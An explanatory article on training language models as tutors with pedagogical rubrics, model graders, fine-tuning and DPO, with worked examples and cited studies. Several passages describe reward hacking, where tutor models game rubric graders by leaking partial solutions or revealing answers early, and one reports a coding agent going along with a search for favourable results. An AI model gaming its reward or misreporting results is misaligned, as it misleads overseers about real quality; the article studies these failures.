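# Training language models as tutors with pedagogical rubrics, and what is lost when a grader model stands in for teachers

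## What it means to train a language model as a tutor

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. Chat assistants built on these models can now answer questions in almost any school or university subject, and students use them for coursework and exam preparation. Researchers and companies have tried to turn these assistants into tutors by training them further to give hints, ask questions and diagnose mistakes instead of handing over the answer. This training requires a measure of good teaching, usually a written list of criteria called a rubric, which another language model usually applies. Researchers have only partly established whether the resulting scores match teachers' judgments or reflect what students go on to learn.

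A pupil solving 2(x + 3) = 14 writes 2x + 3 = 14 as the next line, gets x = 5.5, then pastes the work into a chat window and asks what went wrong. An ordinary assistant explains that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, corrects the line to 2x + 6 = 14 and solves it, giving 2x = 8 and x = 4. The explanation is correct, and the pupil can copy it down. A tutor would more likely say less and leave the pupil to find the error, perhaps by pointing to the first step and asking what the 2 in front of the bracket multiplies. If the pupil is still stuck, the tutor might suggest putting 5.5 back into the original equation, where the left side comes to 17 instead of 14.

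Educators call this kind of help scaffolding. The tutor supports the learner with hints, questions and smaller steps, and withdraws that support as the learner gains competence. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research as showing that withholding help for too long frustrates students, while telling them too soon encourages shallow learning. Giving away the solution the learner was meant to work out is called answer leakage. Timing matters here too, since a full explanation after four honest attempts may be good teaching.

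Ordinary training pushes a model towards the assistant's reply, the worked correction. Developers reward replies that people rate as helpful and, in subjects like mathematics, replies whose final answer matches a known solution. The pupil asked what went wrong, so a rater is likely to find the worked correction responsive and the counter-question a little evasive. The counter-question also contains no final answer for a program to check. In *LearnLM* (2024), the LearnLM Team at Google, which trains tutoring behaviour into the company's Gemini models, describes today's systems as "tuned to present information by default". In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues classified 14,637 replies from a plain assistant to university students and found that more than 95 per cent gave an explanation or a solution.

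In practice, "pedagogical alignment" means training a language model to guide a learner towards an answer when ordinary training would have it supply the answer. Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) gave the approach this name in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*. They observed that "helpful" means something different in education, and they used the term for the aim of training models to follow effective teaching strategies. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, use it for the shift from assistant to tutor.

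A developer can get some of this behaviour without training, by placing written instructions before the conversation. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT ran on such instructions when it launched in 2025. The company accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could make changes quickly, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Instructions have to counteract tendencies the model learned in training, which is one reason to change the training itself.

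### Examples, preferences and rewards

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them to make some replies more probable and others less. Fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on material chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the tutor's side of example dialogues word by word. Educators can write these examples, but good collections are scarce, so many projects have a more capable language model write them. The model can learn from examples what tutoring sounds like, but not which of two plausible replies teaches better. Sonkar and colleagues saw this as the method's main weakness.

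In preference training, the developer collects pairs of replies to the same student and marks the better one in each pair. Training then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. This method combines easily with training on examples. The mathematics tutor in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) is trained on examples and then on preferences.

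In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the tutor model, writes its own replies instead of learning from a fixed set. It often does this over a whole conversation with a simulated student, which is another language model playing the learner. A program then gives what the tutor model wrote a numerical score, called the reward. Training makes high-reward behaviour more probable, and the cycle repeats many times. The developer needs a way to score replies but does not have to write the ideal one.

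Developers can score the final answer to an arithmetic problem by comparing it with the known one. Teaching has no answer key, so they use a rubric. Each criterion, such as whether the tutor avoids revealing the solution or asks the student to explain a step, has a scale or a yes/no test. A grader, which is a language model, reads a tutoring reply or dialogue and scores it against each criterion. The reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Some developers instead use a reward model, which is trained only to output a score or a preference and can learn from people's ratings or another model's.

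### From learning to a score

A tutor should produce durable learning. The pupil with the bracket should be able to expand 5(y − 2) next month, without help. Developers train tutor models on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for this outcome, and never on the outcome itself. The most common proxy involves several substitutions. An educator's judgement of the teaching stands in for learning, a written rubric stands in for the educator, and a stronger model interprets the rubric instead of an educator. In some projects, a smaller reward model then imitates the stronger model.

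The step away from measuring learning itself is the easiest to defend, because measuring learning is slow and expensive. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) measured it for preparation for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. They invited about 70,000 students over two months and got usable data from 2,383. Each of these 2,383 students took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a tutor or in a control group, and took a second test. Even this captured only gains within one session. Reinforcement learning would need such a measurement for every conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems and ran eight simulated dialogues on each, so one pass through the problems would take 80,000 dialogues. The tutor model also changes as it trains, so a result that arrived a month later would describe an earlier version of the model. Dinucu-Jianu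 and colleagues acknowledge that the true measure would be a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

So developers assess the quality of the teaching instead. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a contest for AI-generated teaching videos. They could not measure what viewers learned from each video, so they scored teaching quality "as a proxy for learning". They cite classroom research in which observers' ratings of teaching predicted pupils' gains. That research supports the proxy, but it studied human teachers in classrooms, and developers are assuming that it also applies to tutoring by chat. An educator who reads a transcript can see what the tutor did and what the student typed, but not whether the student retained anything.

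Educators' time is also expensive. The LearnLM Team gathered 10,192 expert assessments of 2,360 conversations for one evaluation comparing its tutor with three rival models. A rubric makes the judgement repeatable and lets outsiders inspect it, but it loses whatever the educator knew and could not write down. In an earlier Google report, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) attributed the slow progress of AI tutors partly to the difficulty of putting teaching intuitions into words. After interviewing schools and education companies, the LearnLM Team concluded that ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult to define", since the right behaviour in one setting can contradict the right behaviour in another. They therefore trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a school or developer supplies, and human raters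 judged how well it did so. This avoids a single definition of good teaching, but someone still has to write the instructions.

Neagu and colleagues found that existing rubrics score what the tutor does and largely leave out whether the student takes up the help, so a well-made hint that the student ignores earns the same mark as one that works.

When a stronger model applies the rubric, grading takes seconds and needs no educator, but the grader can misread replies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of the reply's true quality, random noise, and systematic bias, for instance towards long or flattering text. The noise tends to average out over many replies, but the bias remains, so a tutor model that happens upon the favoured style gets extra reward each time it uses it.

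*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project to train a mathematics tutor that teaches by questioning, used models in place of teachers both to score dialogues and to reward the tutor. Its rubric has eight dimensions, including accuracy, answer leakage, guidance and emotional support. Gemini-3-Pro, a large commercial model, scored tutoring dialogues on each dimension and wrote out its reasons, which yielded 803,000 training instances after filtering. A smaller open model learned to imitate those scores and then supplied the reward for the tutor model. On dialogues held back from its training, the reward model matched Gemini-3-Pro's labels 88 per cent of the time on average, and 79 per cent on the worst dimension. These figures measure only agreement with Gemini-3-Pro, so if Gemini-3-Pro is wrong about what guides a student well, a reward model that copied it perfectly would be wrong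 in the same way. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model may have inherited such biases. As a check on it, they had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of dialogues.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that their more accurate grader cost substantially more to run than their weaker one, which is partly why weak graders remain common in training. Few researchers check afterwards whether people learned. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that 76 had evidence about the quality of the teaching or something stronger. Ten measured learning in people, and one of those ten tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the 88 studies did not set out to show learning, so the low count does not mean they failed, but it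 does show that evidence of learning is scarce. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI describes durable gains as what really matters, but its new measurement system still relies on model graders to score moments of learning, alongside standardised tests.

### Two ways for the score to mislead

These substitutions are not mistakes in themselves, and schools also rely on proxies such as exam marks. Problems start when someone optimises the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Adak and colleagues argue that a tutor trained on a measure can improve its score without any improvement in learning. Machine learning researchers usually call this reward hacking, which means raising the training score in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the score was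 meant to measure. It requires no intent, because training amplifies whatever earns reward. A grader that agreed with educators about ordinary dialogues may disagree with them about the unusual dialogues that training produces.

A grader can misapply a sound rubric. Suppose the rubric forbids revealing the solution, and the tutor model writes to a pupil solving for x: "So 2x = 8. What is 8 divided by 2?" A teacher would see that the tutor has done the algebra and left the pupil only the division. A careless grader would award the point because the message contains a question and doesn't state the value of x. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw tutor models give away parts of the solution in this way when the penalty for poor teaching was low.

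Training can also go wrong when the rubric misdescribes good teaching, even if the grading is accurate. In early experiments for *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a project on tutoring groups of medical students, the reward emphasised whether the students eventually reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor model learned to reveal it early. The students did reach the diagnosis, but the reward left out the requirement that they work it out themselves.

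Grader misreadings and faults in the rubric need different repairs. A better grader, or several graders from different companies, will catch more of the misreadings, but will only enforce a bad criterion more strictly. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for each failure separately, using medical and scientific answers rather than tutoring. To find misreadings, they kept the rubric fixed and compared the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. To find faults in the rubric, they compared strong models that judged with the rubric against strong models that judged overall quality without it. The second comparison still uses a model's opinion as the standard. In tutoring, the corresponding test needs educators who do not see the score, or students who sit an exam.

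The two failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. If a grader passes a heavy hint that an educator would call a giveaway, the grader may have misread the criterion, or the criterion may not specify how heavy a hint can be. Chang and colleagues tried to specify this in advance. Their rubric counts a hint as partial leakage when it is so specific that the student only has to verify an answer, and it allows direct explanation once the student has made enough attempts. The grader still has to judge how many attempts are enough.

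## How teaching quality is written down as a rubric

Research on learning offers broad principles, such as that people learn more when they work something out than when someone tells them. A grader cannot apply such a principle directly to a transcript, so the developer first has to choose a behaviour that would show up in the text, write a criterion for it, describe the levels of a scale, and decide how much each criterion counts towards a single score.

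*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) describes the early steps of writing a rubric in unusual detail. The paper introduces MRBench, a set of 192 mathematics conversations that each stop just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion, with 1,596 possible next replies from human tutors and seven language models. It derives eight dimensions for judging the replies from four principles in the learning sciences.

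One of the principles Maurya and colleagues use is to encourage active learning, which they say a tutor can do by guiding the student in steps and not revealing the answer immediately. The matching criterion is whether the tutor reveals the final answer, and the possible labels are "yes" with a correct answer, "yes" with an incorrect answer, and "no", the desired label. The criterion leaves out "immediately", which they justify on the grounds that their dialogues are short and the mistakes come early. In a longer conversation, though, the label would not distinguish between revealing the answer immediately and explaining it late.

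The rubric captures even less of another principle, which is to manage the load on students' attention and build their habit of checking their own thinking. Maurya and colleagues attach only one dimension to it, "providing guidance", which any correct and relevant hint satisfies.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes "analytic" rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from "atomic" ones, which break quality down into yes/no statements. Yes/no statements are easier to verify, but recording that a hint was slightly too heavy requires a graded scale with a description of each level. The scaffolding scale in *REAT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs from 0, for handing over the answer, to 4, for stepwise guidance that lets the student make the key inference alone. Level 2 covers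 "pseudo-scaffolding", such as asking a rhetorical question and immediately answering it.

Finally the developer combines the scores. In the usual method, each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, the reply earns a score *s*ₖ out of a maximum *m*, and the total is the weighted share of the available points:

total = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ ÷ Σ *w*ₖ*m*

### Three rubrics compared

The eight MRBench dimensions, each with three labels, are mistake identification, mistake location, revealing of the answer, providing guidance, actionability (whether the student can tell what to do next), coherence with what the student has said, tone, and human-likeness. Maurya and colleagues told annotators to treat the dimensions as independent, although they acknowledge that the dimensions influence one another. For example, GPT-4 gave away the answer in about 47 per cent of its replies, yet 76 per cent of its replies earned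 the desired label for guidance, partly because annotators counted the explanation that came with a revealed answer as guidance.

Four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science checked whether the list of dimensions was complete. After each had labelled the replies in eight dialogues, none proposed adding or removing a dimension. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they thought a potential user of the tutor could judge the replies well enough. The check therefore shows that the dimensions made sense to educated readers, but not that teachers would have chosen them.

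Zhou and colleagues use five scales, each from 0 to 4. Besides scaffolding, they score attribution (finding the student's actual misconception), empathy, teaching focus (staying with the current obstacle) and strategy adaptation (changing approach when the student keeps struggling). Some failures cap the score on the relevant scale. Formulaic sympathy, for example, limits the empathy score however warm the wording. A grader can mark strategy adaptation as not applicable when the conversation is too short to tell whether the tutor needed to adapt. Their system leaves the tutor's underlying model unchanged and supplies it with stored lessons from earlier dialogues. GPT-5 scores each tutoring turn in those dialogues, and the scores determine whether the turn is stored as it stands or rewritten first.

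Chang and colleagues score the whole dialogue in PEARL, and the grader also sees the reference solution and a profile of the simulated student. Their eight dimensions are:

- accuracy of the tutor's explanations, calculations and feedback
- control of answer leakage
- completion, meaning that the tutor covers the necessary steps, deals with mistakes and brings the student to the correct answer
- cognitive load, with separate checks on concision, clarity, length and irrelevant material
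- Socratic guidance, meaning questions that keep the student doing most of the solving
- metacognition, meaning prompts that lead students to find their own mistakes and explain or verify their reasoning, and a closing summary of the method
- adaptivity, both in changing strategy when the student is stuck and in adjusting the difficulty of questions
- emotional support.

The leakage dimension allows for timing, which MRBench leaves out.

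| | Maurya and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | One reply | One turn, in context | Whole dialogue |
| Tutor's own accuracy | Part of guidance and mistake location | No separate scale | Own dimension |
| Giving away the answer | Own dimension | Bottom of the scaffolding scale | Own dimension, with timing |
| Diagnosing the error | Two dimensions | Attribution | No separate dimension |
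| Changing approach | Absent | Strategy adaptation | Adaptivity |
| Prompting reflection | Absent | Absent | Metacognition |
| Feelings | Tone | Empathy | Emotional support |

The gaps matter because training on a rubric does not directly reward the tutor model for anything the rubric leaves out. A tutor could diagnose a misconception precisely and then make an arithmetic slip, which none of the REAT scales directly covers. A tutor could also lead a student through a well-paced dialogue to the right answer without establishing why the student went wrong, and PEARL's dimensions would reflect this only indirectly, through completion and metacognition. MRBench labels one reply at a time, so its labels cannot show that a tutor gave the same hint three times in a row.

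Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not capture the tutor's effect on the student's learning. PEARL's completion dimension comes closest to capturing this, since the student has to reach the correct answer, though possibly with a lot of help.

### How weights decide which reply wins

Suppose the pupil who turned 2(x + 3) = 14 into 2x + 3 = 14 has already had one hint. The tutor asked what the 2 in front of the bracket multiplies. The pupil answered "the x", wrote the same line again and added, "I never get these."

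One possible reply is short: "Look at the bracket again. Which terms does the 2 apply to?" The other is warmer: "These catch a lot of people out, and the rest of your working is sound. Picture two bags, each with x sweets and 3 mints. How many mints is that? Six, so your line should be 2x + 6 = 14. Can you finish it?"

The short reply earns full marks for scaffolding on the REAT scales, since the pupil still has to make the inference. It also addresses the right misconception and stays on it. It scores 0 for empathy because it ignores the pupil's discouragement, and 2 for strategy adaptation because it only rewords the earlier hint. The warmer reply does well on empathy and adaptation because it responds to the discouragement and switches to an analogy. But it answers its own question, which is pseudo-scaffolding and falls at level 2 on the scaffolding scale. It also loses a point for focus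 by moving on to the rest of the equation, which the pupil can already solve. Another scorer might differ by a point on some scales.

| Scale | Short reply | Warmer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | 4 | 2 |
| Attribution | 4 | 4 |
| Empathy | 0 | 4 |
| Teaching focus | 4 | 3 |
| Strategy adaptation | 2 | 4 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 14/20 = 0.70 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| **Total, scaffolding weighted 3** | 22/28 = 0.79 | 21/28 = 0.75 |

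With equal weights, the warmer reply wins easily. With a weight of 3 on scaffolding and 1 on everything else, the short reply wins, as it does at any scaffolding weight above 2.5. If the grader marks strategy adaptation as not applicable, that threshold drops to 1.5, so skipping the scale changes the winner when the scaffolding weight is between 1.5 and 2.5. In reinforcement learning, the choice of weights would push the tutor model towards one style of reply or the other, even with the same scores from the grader.

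Choosing weights therefore means judging how much each aspect of teaching matters. If scaffolding has a weight of 3 and empathy a weight of 1, a one-level improvement in scaffolding counts as much as a three-level improvement in empathy, for every pupil and at every point in the conversation. A teacher might well want empathy to count for more when a pupil is about to give up, but accept these weights for a more confident pupil making the same mistake.

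The published MRBench results show the same sensitivity. Maurya and colleagues report each dimension separately and leave the relative importance of the dimensions to later work. Averaging their eight percentages gives Anthropic's Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, both 2024 models, about 76 each. Without tone and human-likeness, Llama leads by 84 to 76. Most of the change comes from tone, because annotators called 55 per cent of Sonnet's replies encouraging and only 16 per cent of Llama's. Maurya and colleagues judged Llama the most effective of the models, which implies that they did not give tone equal weight.

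A weighted sum also lets a high score on one scale make up for a low score on another. Zhou and colleagues limit this by sending a turn back for revision if its overall score is too low or if its score on any single scale falls below a minimum. With a minimum of 1, the short reply to the pupil would go back because it scored 0 for empathy, whatever the weights. They publish the level descriptions but not the weights used for the overall score.

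Chang and colleagues apply a stricter rule to one dimension, setting every other score in the dialogue to zero if the tutor does not complete the instruction. Otherwise they average the criteria within each dimension and by default weight the dimensions equally in training. Accuracy has no such rule, so a dialogue that contains a mathematical error but still reaches the right answer can earn credit on the other seven dimensions. Averaging also gives some criteria weights that nobody deliberately chose. Concision is one of four checks on cognitive load, so it supplies a quarter of that dimension's score, while changing strategy for a stuck student is one of two checks on adaptivity and supplies half.

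Chen and colleagues describe a more general problem with flat sums, which is that some criteria only make sense when others are met. An encouraging, clearly worded next step helps little if the tutor has misdiagnosed the error, yet a flat sum still awards points for tone and clarity. They also describe a study outside education that compared rubric dimensions with business conversion rates. Some dimensions tracked conversion closely and others hardly at all, and including the uninformative ones weakened the signal from the rest. The equivalent in tutoring would be to weight each dimension by how well it predicts what students later remember. None of these three rubrics is weighted this way.

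### Rubrics written by a stronger model

Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten for each. Many developers therefore have a stronger model write the rubric. The simplest way is to describe the task to the model and ask it to break good performance down into criteria. A rubric made this way describes good replies in general, but it may miss the particular faults of the model being trained.

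The alternative is to show the stronger model some of its own replies and some from the weaker model being trained, and have it name the differences. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, call their version ROPD. For each problem, the stronger model receives four of its own replies and eight from the weaker model, then writes between four and twelve weighted yes/no criteria. Seeing the weaker model's replies helps it avoid criteria that all eight pass or all eight fail, which contribute nothing to training because they don't separate better attempts from worse ones. Using several replies from the stronger model makes the rubric less likely to require one particular route to the answer. The stronger model then grades the replies one at a time, without being told which model wrote each one.

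One example problem is to find a whole number *n* for which *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 is divisible by 2024. There is none, because the expression is always odd and 2024 is even. The rubric gave 5 points for stating an explicit final answer, 5 for spotting the odd–even conflict, 4 for a correct factorisation, 5 for a coherent argument and 3 for avoiding guesses. An attempt that missed only the odd–even conflict scored 17 out of 22 (0.77), while an attempt with an invented derivation and a guessed answer of 337 scored 5 (0.23). When a grader gave each attempt one overall mark instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

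The invented derivation received its 5 points for stating an answer, which is a reasonable criterion for solving problems but close to the opposite of what a tutoring rubric should reward. ROPD also treats the stronger model's replies as the standard. Hong and colleagues tested it on mathematics, science, medicine and instruction-following, where benchmarks can show whether that model performs better, but a more capable model is not necessarily a better tutor. Lee and colleagues found that a plain assistant nearly always explained or solved, so comparing replies with those of such a model could easily produce a criterion like "gives a complete worked explanation". A developer using this method for tutoring would first have to establish that the stronger model's replies were better teaching.

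Tests of model-written rubrics give some reason for caution, though the main ones used general tasks rather than tutoring. Chen and colleagues report a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of replies in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised graders' accuracy by 27 per cent on average. The model-written rubrics emphasised surface features such as format and length, and neglected unstated requirements such as whether a task was feasible. In another test, GPT-4o picked the better reply 55.6 per cent of the time with no rubric and 42.9 per cent with an unrefined model-written one, so a poor rubric can be worse than none. For tutoring, the obvious worry is that model-written rubrics will miss unstated requirements.

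*Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) shows how much of an evaluation's design a developer can now delegate to AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built an AI tutor, evaluated it and wrote up the results under Magee's direction. Language models also played the learner and judged the teaching. The evaluation attributed gains of 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations to one set of instructions to treat the learner as an autonomous person. These effects are very large, but no educator or learner supplied an independent standard for them. Magee recounts that when the early experiments turned into an exhaustive search for favourable results, the agent went along with it and planned a correction only after Magee proposed one.

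Rubrics for short written answers can be tested more firmly, because the marks can exist before the rubric does. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) worked with six collections of student answers, four of which had scores but no written rubric. For those four, they had language models write a description of each score level, and they kept the original scores except for merging some categories of wrong answer. A developer can check such descriptions by using them to mark fresh answers and comparing the results with the original marks. Doing the same for tutoring dialogues would require a comparable set of marks that teachers gave before anyone wrote the rubric.

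Developers can also use such marks to improve a rubric. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a model repeatedly revised its criteria wherever its scores differed from human scores. Even a rubric that began as a minimal draft ended up matching those people had written. They also describe an approach in which a model drafts the rubric and experts refine it once before models apply it at scale. Both approaches use people's judgement but leave most of the writing to a model.

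## Training on examples and preferences from a stronger model

A developer still has to turn a rubric into training data. One cheap way is to put the rubric in a stronger model's instructions and have that model write example replies, or pairs of one better and one worse reply.

### Imitating example dialogues

For supervised fine-tuning, developers cut each dialogue into separate training examples, one for each tutor turn. The model receives everything up to that turn and predicts the tutor's reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If *x* is the dialogue so far and the reply consists of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

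loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Reducing the total makes the example reply more probable, whatever its merits as teaching. If the tutor in the example wrote "Try again", the model learns to write "Try again".

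Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, fine-tuned the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on replies from two sources. The first was MathDial, a collection of mathematics dialogues in which crowd workers played the tutor and GPT-3.5 played the student, and the second was GPT-4o with the rubric in its instructions. GPT-4o then graded the results out of 10. The model scored 7.20 before fine-tuning, 4.73 after training on the crowd workers' replies and 8.93 after training on GPT-4o's. The crowd workers' own replies scored 6.97, since many were short and only told the student to try again. These results suggest that a tutor model picks up the habits of its source, but they are poor evidence that GPT-4o teaches better than people, because the crowd workers had not been following this rubric and GPT-4o was grading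 imitations of its own replies.

Training a model on the student's side of a dialogue can damage its general abilities. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model, on 648 tutoring conversations about biology. They trained one version to predict the student's turns, including the mistakes. The smaller Vicuna model's score then fell from 53 to 41 per cent on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that require reasoning. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, its score fell from 33 to 24 per cent. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge hardly changed.

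Adak and colleagues describe this as a harm of training on student–tutor dialogue, but the experiment's control indicates that the damage came mainly from imitating students' errors. The control, a version of the model trained to predict the tutor's turns in the same conversations, scored 52 per cent on ARC and 35 on TruthfulQA, close to the original. When the models had to write short answers to the TruthfulQA questions instead of choosing them, overlap with the reference answers on one measure fell from 51 for the original to 47 for the control and 30 for the version that imitated students.

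A developer who only wants a tutor can avoid most of this harm by computing the loss on the tutor's turns alone, as in the formula above. The harm is harder to avoid when one model must play both tutor and student. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk put special markers around the student's turns so that the model could learn when to imitate a mistake, but the ARC score recovered only to 45 per cent.

### Direct preference optimisation

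Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used method of preference training. For one dialogue with a preferred and a rejected reply, the loss is

loss = −log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*) ÷ *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*) ÷ *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the instruction and the dialogue so far
- *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one
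- *π* is the tutor model during training, and *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to the whole reply *y*
- *π*₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the tutor model from before preference training, usually after fine-tuning on examples
- *β* is a positive number that controls how far the tutor model can usefully move from the reference
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

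In the earlier example of the discouraged pupil who wrote 2x + 3 = 14, a weight of 3 on scaffolding gives the short reply about the bracket a score of 0.79 and the warmer reply with the bags of sweets a score of 0.75. The short reply is therefore *y*⁺ and the warmer one is *y*⁻. When training begins, the tutor model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

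Suppose that some training has tripled the tutor model's original probability of giving the short reply and cut that of the warmer reply to a third. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −1.10, a difference of 2.20. With *β* at 0.1, the value inside the sigmoid is 0.22, σ(0.22) is 0.555, and the loss has fallen only to 0.589. With *β* at 0.5, the same change gives σ(1.10) = 0.75 and a loss of 0.288. With a low *β*, training therefore keeps changing the model well past the point where a high *β* would have slowed the change. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1 because they found that their tutor needed to move a long way from the reference model.

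The loss does not depend on how much better the preferred reply was. A pair scored 0.79 and 0.75 counts as much as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.10. Developers can drop pairs with similar scores before training. For example, Scarlatos and colleagues formed a pair only when the two scores differed by more than 0.1, which would exclude the first pair above.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even if the preferred reply becomes less probable, as long as the rejected reply becomes less probable faster. The model may then be moving towards a third kind of reply that nobody has compared with either.

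### From GPT-4's choices to the student's next answer

In the 2024 paper that named pedagogical alignment, Sonkar and colleagues used this kind of training to discourage tutors from giving answers away. They had no human preference data, so they built a preference dataset from GPT-4's behaviour. GPT-4 played both student and tutor in 1,738 conversations on college biology. Before each reply, the tutor labelled the quality of the student's last answer, the action to take, and progress on the current subproblem. It could, for example, point out the mistake and offer a hint. The instructions reserved giving the solution for students who had failed several times.

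Sonkar and colleagues fine-tuned small models on part of this material, then had each small model and GPT-4 respond to the same student turns. Whenever the two disagreed on any label, GPT-4's reply became the preferred one and the small model's the rejected one. On held-out conversations, Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4's labels 64 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on examples and 77 per cent after DPO. The example-trained version's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75 per cent in the early rounds to 60 per cent by the eighth, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75 per cent. Training, generating pairs and evaluating took about 18 GPU-hours per model.

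The method is cheap because it assumes that GPT-4's choice is the better teaching. Its figures, like the agreement figures for PEARL's reward model, cannot show whether that assumption is correct.

A second measurement, perplexity, tested answer leakage more directly. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Before training, Llama's perplexity was 2.02 for a hint and 2.04 for a premature solution. After fine-tuning on examples the figures were 1.77 and 2.44, and after DPO they were 1.70 and 2.45. In both Llama and Mistral, fine-tuning on examples accounted for most of the drop in the probability of premature solutions, and DPO mainly made hints somewhat more probable, although Sonkar and colleagues credit preference training with a dramatic improvement. Zephyr was the only one of the three models in which DPO also made premature solutions noticeably less likely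 than fine-tuning had.

A reply that matches GPT-4's choice may still leave the student unable to continue. Scarlatos and colleagues therefore added a prediction of what the student would do next. For each tutor turn they collected four candidate replies: the crowd worker's, one from GPT-4o with the rubric in its instructions, and one each from two smaller Llama models with only a general instruction to tutor. GPT-4o gave each candidate an overall rubric mark. A separate model, LLMKT, estimated the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. The combined score was

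score = *λc* + (1 − *λ*)*r*

where *c* is the predicted chance of a correct answer, *r* is the rubric mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the balance between them, normally 0.5.

Llama 3.1 8B was first fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies and then trained with DPO on 9,662 preference pairs. After this training, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the crowd workers. The rubric score was 9.37 out of 10, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. Raising *λ* generally increased the predicted chance of a correct answer but lowered the rubric score.

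One of their dialogues shows where the gain came from. In the problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o worked out the profit on each half dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 for GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 for the trained tutor's. The higher figure is to be expected, because the student only has to halve 50. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the trained tutor's questions usually required more than this, but that it raised the prediction mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks.

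GPT-4o graded both replies 10 out of 10, although Scarlatos and colleagues thought the reply GPT-4o had written gave away half the solution. Under their rubric, the tutor should not reveal the final answer, which is $500 here, and neither reply does. The grader may have applied this criterion correctly. If so, the fault is in the rubric, which has no item against doing the intermediate steps for the student.

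Two university students compared the tutors on 50 turns and favoured the trained one on both measures, but they barely agreed with each other. The correlation between them was 0.15 for their rubric marks and 0.06 for their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer, where 0 means no relationship. LLMKT's predictions have better support. Given one correct and one incorrect student answer, it identifies which is which about 76 per cent of the time. However, the answers in that test also came from MathDial, where GPT-3.5 played the student.

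Even a perfect prediction of the student's next answer covers only one step. If the tutor asks for 14 − 6, the pupil with the bracket will probably get it right without understanding where the 6 came from. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* argues more generally that the best tutor for a single turn may be one that gives answers away. It proposes choosing broad teaching actions from a compact summary of the student's state, to help the student eventually solve the problem independently.

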